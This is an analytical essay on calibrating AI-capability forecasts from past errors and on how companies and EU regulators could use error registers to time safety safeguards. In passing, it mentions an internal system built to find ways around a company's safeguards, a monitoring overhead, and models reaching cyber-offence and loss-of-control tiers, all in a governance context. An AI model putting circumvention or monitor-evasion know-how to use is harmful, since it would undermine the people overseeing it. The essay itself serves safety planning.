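A lasting change in pace is harder for an uncertainty band to cover than a single surprising year. If the pace stays at twice the forecast, the error grows by 1.1 every year. A 90% band that widens with the square root of the horizon, as it should if yearly errors are independent, no longer covers that error after about three years. A band based on past one-year errors can therefore cover a doubling of the pace next year, but not one that continues until 2031.

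Past errors don't account for breaks in the pace of progress larger than any in the record. Barber and colleagues note that if the next case bears no resemblance to the past ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. A forecaster who thinks such a break is possible has to use judgement to allow for it in the uncertainty band.

### Adding scenarios

A forecaster can allow for a change of pace by using a mixture, which gives most of the probability to the band based on past errors and the rest to scenarios in which the pace changes. Ho and colleagues note that progress could slow down if growth in training compute slows, or speed up if AI accelerates AI research.

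Suppose the best METR time horizon is 25 hours and has been doubling every four months. If the trend continues, it will double three times over the next year, to 200 hours. Past errors suggest a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, so a 90% band runs from about 80 to 500 hours, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. A forecaster then adds two scenarios with the same spread. The central result is 1.5 doublings, or 71 hours, if progress runs at half speed, and six doublings, or 1,600 hours, if it runs at double speed.

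| Trend continues | Slowdown | Acceleration | Median | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 200 hours | 80–500 hours |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 190 hours | 60–800 hours |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 200 hours | 60–1,600 hours |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 220 hours | 60–2,300 hours |

The top of the band depends almost entirely on the chance of acceleration. Raising that chance from 5% to 20% hardly moves the median but nearly triples the top of the band, from 800 hours to 2,300 (more than a year of full-time work). No past error justifies choosing one probability over the other. The index data contain one clear change of trend in four years, which is compatible with any rate from less than one change a century to more than one a year.

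The forecaster should therefore publish the weights, so that readers who disagree about AI-driven acceleration can substitute their own, and show the band with and without the scenarios. A single band also describes a mixture poorly. In the last row, most of the probability lies near either 200 or 1,600 hours, with little in between.

The scenarios can easily double-count past surprises. If the record of errors includes years when progress was 1.5 times as fast as expected, adding a scenario for another such year would make the band too wide. A scenario should describe a change that the error-based band doesn't already cover. In this example, a scenario where the pace doubles meets that test, because it adds three doublings to the forecast and the band is only ±1.3 doublings.

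Forecasters can update the weights as results come in, before the year ends. After six months, the trend predicts 1.5 doublings and the acceleration scenario predicts three. If errors grow with the square root of time, the standard deviation at that point is about 0.57 doublings. Observing three doublings would then raise the probability of acceleration from 20% to about 91%, while observing 1.5 would lower it to below 1%.

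## How could AI companies and public bodies use error-based bands?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models already forecast when those models will become more dangerous. European rules call for such forecasts, and some of the companies' own safety policies depend on them. But none of the documents discussed below requires a company to compare its past forecasts with what happened. This comparison would take little work and would create the first error record for forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

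### The European forecasting duty

The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can meet them by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs must write a safety framework. For serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It can also use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies.

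Past errors could improve this kind of forecast. Companies must make their best efforts to gather information for the estimates after a model goes on sale. They must also assess, at least every 12 months, whether their framework suits their models and whether they have followed it. But the assessment doesn't have to cover how last year's estimates turned out.

The Code's rule on safety margins comes closest to requiring error-based bands. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a margin for uncertainty, and one listed example of that uncertainty is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This phrase refers to risk assessments, so it may not cover estimates of timing. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, could settle this through guidance, without waiting for the Code to be revised.

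The AI Office has at least discussed how to make the forecasts. In February 2026, it set up a taskforce for the Code's 29 signatories (newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 2026). At the taskforce's third meeting, participants considered combining estimates from different companies into an industry view (CADE, *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*). The fourth meeting, in July, focused on monitoring and copyright (CADE, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*).

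A combined estimate would hide what each company expects, which might make companies more willing to contribute. But it would be hard to score, because companies define their own tiers and will pass them on different dates, leaving no single outcome to compare it with. Someone would have to keep the individual estimates too. The template framework from METR (2025) already has a section for each company's estimates, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

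### Forecasts in the companies' own policies

Anthropic has already declared a safety threshold met because of a forecast. The threshold, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, and if automated research could plausibly explain much of the difference. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold.

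Anthropic could make this expectation easy to check by publishing a number and a date. Without them, nobody will be able to tell in 2027 whether the forecast was right. For example, the record score on Epoch AI's capabilities index had been rising by 14 points a year, so doubling that pace would mean going from 174 in November 2026 to 202 a year later. The policy's baseline excludes progress that owes much to AI, so the right figure may be lower, and Anthropic may prefer another measure.

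Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its policy requires each report to review changes to its safeguards and any safety goals it missed. Anthropic could also review its forecasts in these reports.

A record of past forecasting errors could also have helped Anthropic keep a safety buffer it dropped. The first version of its policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a threshold of dangerous capability, so that testers would notice the danger in time. Anthropic removed the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer. In a note on the change, it added that quantitative predictions "may become necessary".

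Google uses a buffer but has not published its size. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers set "alert thresholds" meant to warn them if a model could reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. Google DeepMind (2024) had also promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached such a level.

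The size of the buffer should depend on how far capabilities could advance between two assessments. Suppose that a critical level corresponds to a METR time horizon of 100 hours, that time horizons double every four months, and that Google assesses its models every six months. An alert threshold of 35 hours would cover only the expected progress between assessments, which is 1.5 doublings. A model just below that threshold would have a 50% chance of having a successor above 100 hours by the next assessment.

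Past errors show how much earlier the alert needs to be. If forecasts typically miss by 0.8 doublings after a year, they miss by about 0.57 after six months. To keep the chance of a late alert to 5%, the buffer needs another 1.645 × 0.57 = 0.93 doublings, or 2.4 in total. The alert should therefore go off at about 19 hours.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework made a team responsible for "forecasting of risks" and regular reporting. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the public summary of the framework it wrote for the European Code. The summary defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but contains no estimate of when OpenAI's models will reach them. The full version, which only the AI Office receives, may include estimates.

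One of these forecasts could have been checked very soon. The top tier for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, describes the company's Astra model in almost the same terms. If Astra belongs in the top tier, OpenAI's models reached it no more than 96 days after the summary came out. A forecast of one year would have been wrong by a factor of almost four. OpenAI would also have to add a tier, because the Code requires at least one that the model hasn't reached.

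### A register and a table of errors

A scheme for measuring these errors could have four steps:

1. Each company enters its forecasts in a dated register. Every entry has a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, and a rule for deciding when the event has happened.
2. An independent scorer applies the rules and calculates the errors.
3. The scorer publishes a table of the errors once a year, sorted by quantity and horizon.
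4. Anyone who makes a new forecast takes the width of the band from the table, or gives a written reason for choosing a different width.

A first version of the table could use public forecasts. It might look like this, with errors for benchmarks in log-odds and errors for METR time horizons in doublings:

| Quantity | Horizon | Forecasts | Separate outcomes | Average error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
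| Benchmark scores (contest and survey medians) | About a year | 10 | 10 | +0.45 | 0.81 |
| METR time horizon (trends from January 2026) | 10 months | 3 | 1 | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| METR time horizon (trends from March 2025) | 20 months | 2 | 1 | +0.85 | 1.35 |
| Date of reaching the next risk tier | Any | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The table's last row, which companies and regulators need most, is empty. The table counts separate outcomes because errors in forecasts of the same outcome aren't independent.

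The European estimates could fill the last row, though slowly. If ten companies each forecast three risks, their forecasts will eventually yield 30 outcomes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, those outcomes would measure the average error only about as well as three independent ones. Some tiers may also take years to reach. Tiers differ between companies, so an error at OpenAI may not be a good guide to one at Google.

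Forecasting test scores would produce results sooner. OpenAI, for example, decides in advance which scores on its tests would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. Its staff could forecast its models' scores on those tests three, six and twelve months ahead, which would give several errors a year for each risk. These errors would show how well the company can predict the capabilities behind a tier, although the forecasts wouldn't cover the final judgement about the tier itself.

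Even updating the table yearly may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments won't be enough if AI transforms the economy and society in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. The scorer could add each error to the table as soon as the outcome is known, but still review the method only once a year.

The fourth step leaves room for judgement, much like the practice Reifschneider and Tulip describe at the Federal Reserve, where officials rate current uncertainty against the past average. A company might argue for a narrower band because it has already installed the computers for its next model, so the date depends mainly on the training schedule. After a few years, the scorer could check whether such adjustments had improved the bands or just made them narrower.

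The scorer should not work for the companies. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about. The AI Office has the best access, since signatories to the Code must send it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. But the experts who led the drafting of the Code complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record, and such a unit would be well suited to keeping the register.

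A government institute with technical staff, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could also do the scoring, as could the Forecasting Research Institute, which has experience with long-running panels. Any scorer will make mistakes and needs to correct them in public. For example, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for revising its report after readers found an error in how it had framed a survey question.

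International bodies could use the error table even if they don't run the register. In its first year, an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities of future AI. Its scenarios were then a key input to a meeting on global AI governance, according to the OECD (2025). Nobody can score a scenario that has no date or probability, but the group could state which measurable results each scenario implies for the following year. The International AI Safety Report, a regular review of evidence for governments, could include the table next to any forecasts it cites.

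### When to start building safeguards

The table could change a company's decision. Suppose a company's median forecast is that its models will reach a risk threshold in 18 months, and the safeguards it will then need take 9 months to build. It therefore plans to start building them in 9 months, so that they are ready in month 18.

This plan has a 50% chance of failing, because a median forecast is as likely to be too late as too early. To estimate how early the threshold could arrive, the company looks up the ratios of actual to forecast time in the error table. The 10th percentile is 0.4, so one threshold in ten arrived in less than 40% of the forecast time. The early edge of the new band is therefore 40% of the 18-month forecast, or 7.2 months.

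Safeguards take longer than that to build, so the company can't get the risk of being late down to 10% even by starting today. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve and their median is 1, these are the chances that the threshold comes first:

| Start building | Safeguards ready | Chance that the threshold comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 9 | 17% |
| In 3 months | Month 12 | 29% |
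| In 6 months | Month 15 | 40% |
| In 9 months | Month 18 | 50% |

To keep the risk at 10%, the company should have started building the safeguards when the median forecast was still 9 ÷ 0.4 = 22.5 months away. It is now four and a half months behind. It could look for a faster way to build them, or prepare to restrict access to the model until they are ready. Under the European Code, a company that can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable has to act before going ahead, for instance by limiting or delaying the release.

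A real company couldn't do this calculation yet. The conformal ranking rule requires at least nine past ratios to set an early edge at the 10th percentile. Until the register contains that many, a company would have to use ratios from forecasts of other milestones and assume that dangerous capabilities are about as hard to predict as those milestones.

The median itself may be biased. If thresholds usually arrive sooner than forecast, the median ratio will be below 1 and every chance in the table will be higher.

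### OpenAI's research goals

OpenAI has published two target dates that outsiders could try to score. In October 2025 it set goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first goal. If we treat that target date as a forecast, the error was about zero.

But a company's goal can differ from its forecast. It may set a goal it has a 20% chance of reaching, to motivate staff, or one it has a 95% chance of reaching, because success looks good. OpenAI could also move people and computers to the project as the deadline approached. Meeting the goal this way would be weak evidence that the company can predict capabilities it isn't trying to produce, such as skill at designing weapons.

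OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as an intern. Its agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which would have narrowly missed a 50% threshold but met a 40% one. Because both thresholds seem reasonable, someone has to choose one before the result is known.

OpenAI could still turn the March 2028 goal into a forecast. It would need to publish the probability of success by that date and the dates by which it thinks success is 10% and 90% likely. It would also need a rule for judging success, for example that its agents complete at least half of a sample of month-long research projects chosen and graded by outsiders.

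Anthropic already does something similar for its safety work, archiving former goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* with their original wording, target date and outcome. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October 2026. The work took 229 days instead of the planned 316, a ratio of actual to planned time of 0.72.

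Two changes would make such an archive much more useful for measuring errors. Anthropic should give a number instead of "moderate confidence", which could mean 50% or 80%. A scorer would also have to add the goals that are still open, including overdue ones, because the archive contains only goals the company has completed or substantially changed. Without the open goals, the record would be biased towards early arrivals, like any list of settled dates.

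### Secret results

AI companies may object that they can't share the results needed to score their forecasts. Test scores for an unreleased model can help competitors, and details of how it performs on weapons tasks could help attackers.

The scorer needs to see these results, but the public doesn't. A table could list ratios of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 for a company's forecasts of dangerous capabilities without identifying the capabilities. To prove that nobody changed a forecast later, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast on the day it makes it. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but changing the text would change the code.

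Outsiders have also started to work with confidential material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors like these could score a company's forecasts during the same visit, though it would be better if the company didn't choose the assessors.

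In November 2026 OpenAI decided to publish how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI suggests using it with other tests to decide when a model has reached a safety threshold. If OpenAI updated this series regularly, anyone could forecast the next value and measure the error. The series would be less useful for forecasting dangerous capabilities, because a small improvement in predicting text can go with a large improvement in hacking.

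### Vague and convenient forecasts

A company has several reasons not to publish its real forecast. It could publish a later date to put off expensive safeguards, or an earlier one to impress investors. It could also avoid embarrassment by giving a vague range, and the Code allows "time ranges" without specifying how likely the outcome should be to fall inside them.

Asking for percentiles makes vagueness measurable, and a suitable score makes it costly. For an 80% range from l to u, the interval score is

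(u − l) + 10 × the distance by which the outcome misses the range.

Lower scores are better. For other ranges, the penalty factor is 2 divided by the permitted miss rate, which here is 0.2. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving their true 10th and 90th percentiles. These are the scores, in months, for three ranges that a company might publish in the example above:

| Stated 80% range | Score if the threshold comes in month 7 | Score if it comes in month 18 |
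|---|---|---|
| 15 to 21 months | 86 | 6 |
| 7 to 40 months | 33 | 33 |
| 1 to 120 months | 119 | 119 |

The vaguest range contains both outcomes but gets the worst score for each. The narrow range scores best if the company is right and badly if it isn't.

Scores are useful only if companies care about them. Letting a company's past errors determine its buffer would be a better incentive than fining it for bad scores. A company with small past errors would get a narrower band with a later start, so it could begin its safeguards later. A company with large errors, or no error record, would have to begin earlier. Fines would be a mistake because companies would dispute every outcome and register as few forecasts as possible.

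That incentive makes it even more important that outsiders judge the outcomes. A company can make its forecast come true by waiting to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The judgement is often difficult even for a company trying to get it right. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

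Companies can also change the outcome for good reasons. OpenAI says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. If it had forecast that a model would reach a threshold in early 2027, the pause might make the forecast wrong even if OpenAI had not misjudged how capabilities would develop. The register should therefore state whether a forecast assumes that there will be no long pause. If one occurs, the scorer can record the error separately rather than delete it, because people preparing for the threshold also need to know how often plans change.

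### Wide bands as an excuse to wait

A band as wide as 7 to 40 months can make it seem that nobody knows anything. A company or government that would rather do nothing might then say it will act when forecasts are more precise.

In the safeguards example, the opposite is true. If the 10th percentile of past ratios were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the early edge of the band would move from 7.2 months to 5.4, so the company would need to start even sooner. Sarma and colleagues compare the situation to defence planning, where officials prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

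The late edge of the band matters too, since safeguards cost money and may be out of date by the time a company needs them. In the example, starting now instead of in nine months lowers the chance of being late from 50% to 17%. The early start is worth it if its extra cost is less than a third of the harm from being late. This will often be true for a filter on a model's answers, but it is much less clear for a law that stops a whole industry from training larger models.

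When bands are wide, AI companies and public bodies have good reason to choose measures they can reverse or adjust. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should lead to a reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A band can help schedule checks for those observations, the first of which should come well before the earliest date in the band.

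### Could companies just test their models?

Most company frameworks rely on evaluations, tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. For an existing model, a test is better evidence than a forecast made a year earlier, so forecasting the result may seem unnecessary if the tests are good.

However, a test can give very little notice. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, after evaluations over the previous few days had raised concerns. It announced the concerns the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and confirmed 25 days later, on 1 September, that Astra met the threshold. Safeguards that take nine months to build would not have been ready by then if work on them had started only when the tests raised concerns.

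Astra was still unreleased, so OpenAI could hold it back while working on safeguards. The best argument for relying on tests is that delays in safeguards do much less harm if the company is willing to wait for them before release. But holding back a release doesn't protect a model from theft or stop it from causing damage inside the company. Safeguards against those risks have to be in place when training ends, and perhaps earlier.

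Companies also have to plan for the resources that safeguards use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If a company learns that it needs such monitoring only when it tests a model, it has to take computing power from other work. The rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Constantin describes, would be a good opportunity to bring back the first version's forecasting work and add a record of forecast errors.

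Anthropic can't apply its threshold for AI research using tests alone, because the threshold depends partly on the progress the company expects. Google's alert thresholds also depend on a forecast, since testers have to decide how far a model could advance before the next assessment. A company that doesn't use forecasts has to be ready to leave a finished model unused while it builds safeguards. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons double two and a half times in nine months, so if a company waited nine months, its model could be well behind its competitors' by the time it was released.
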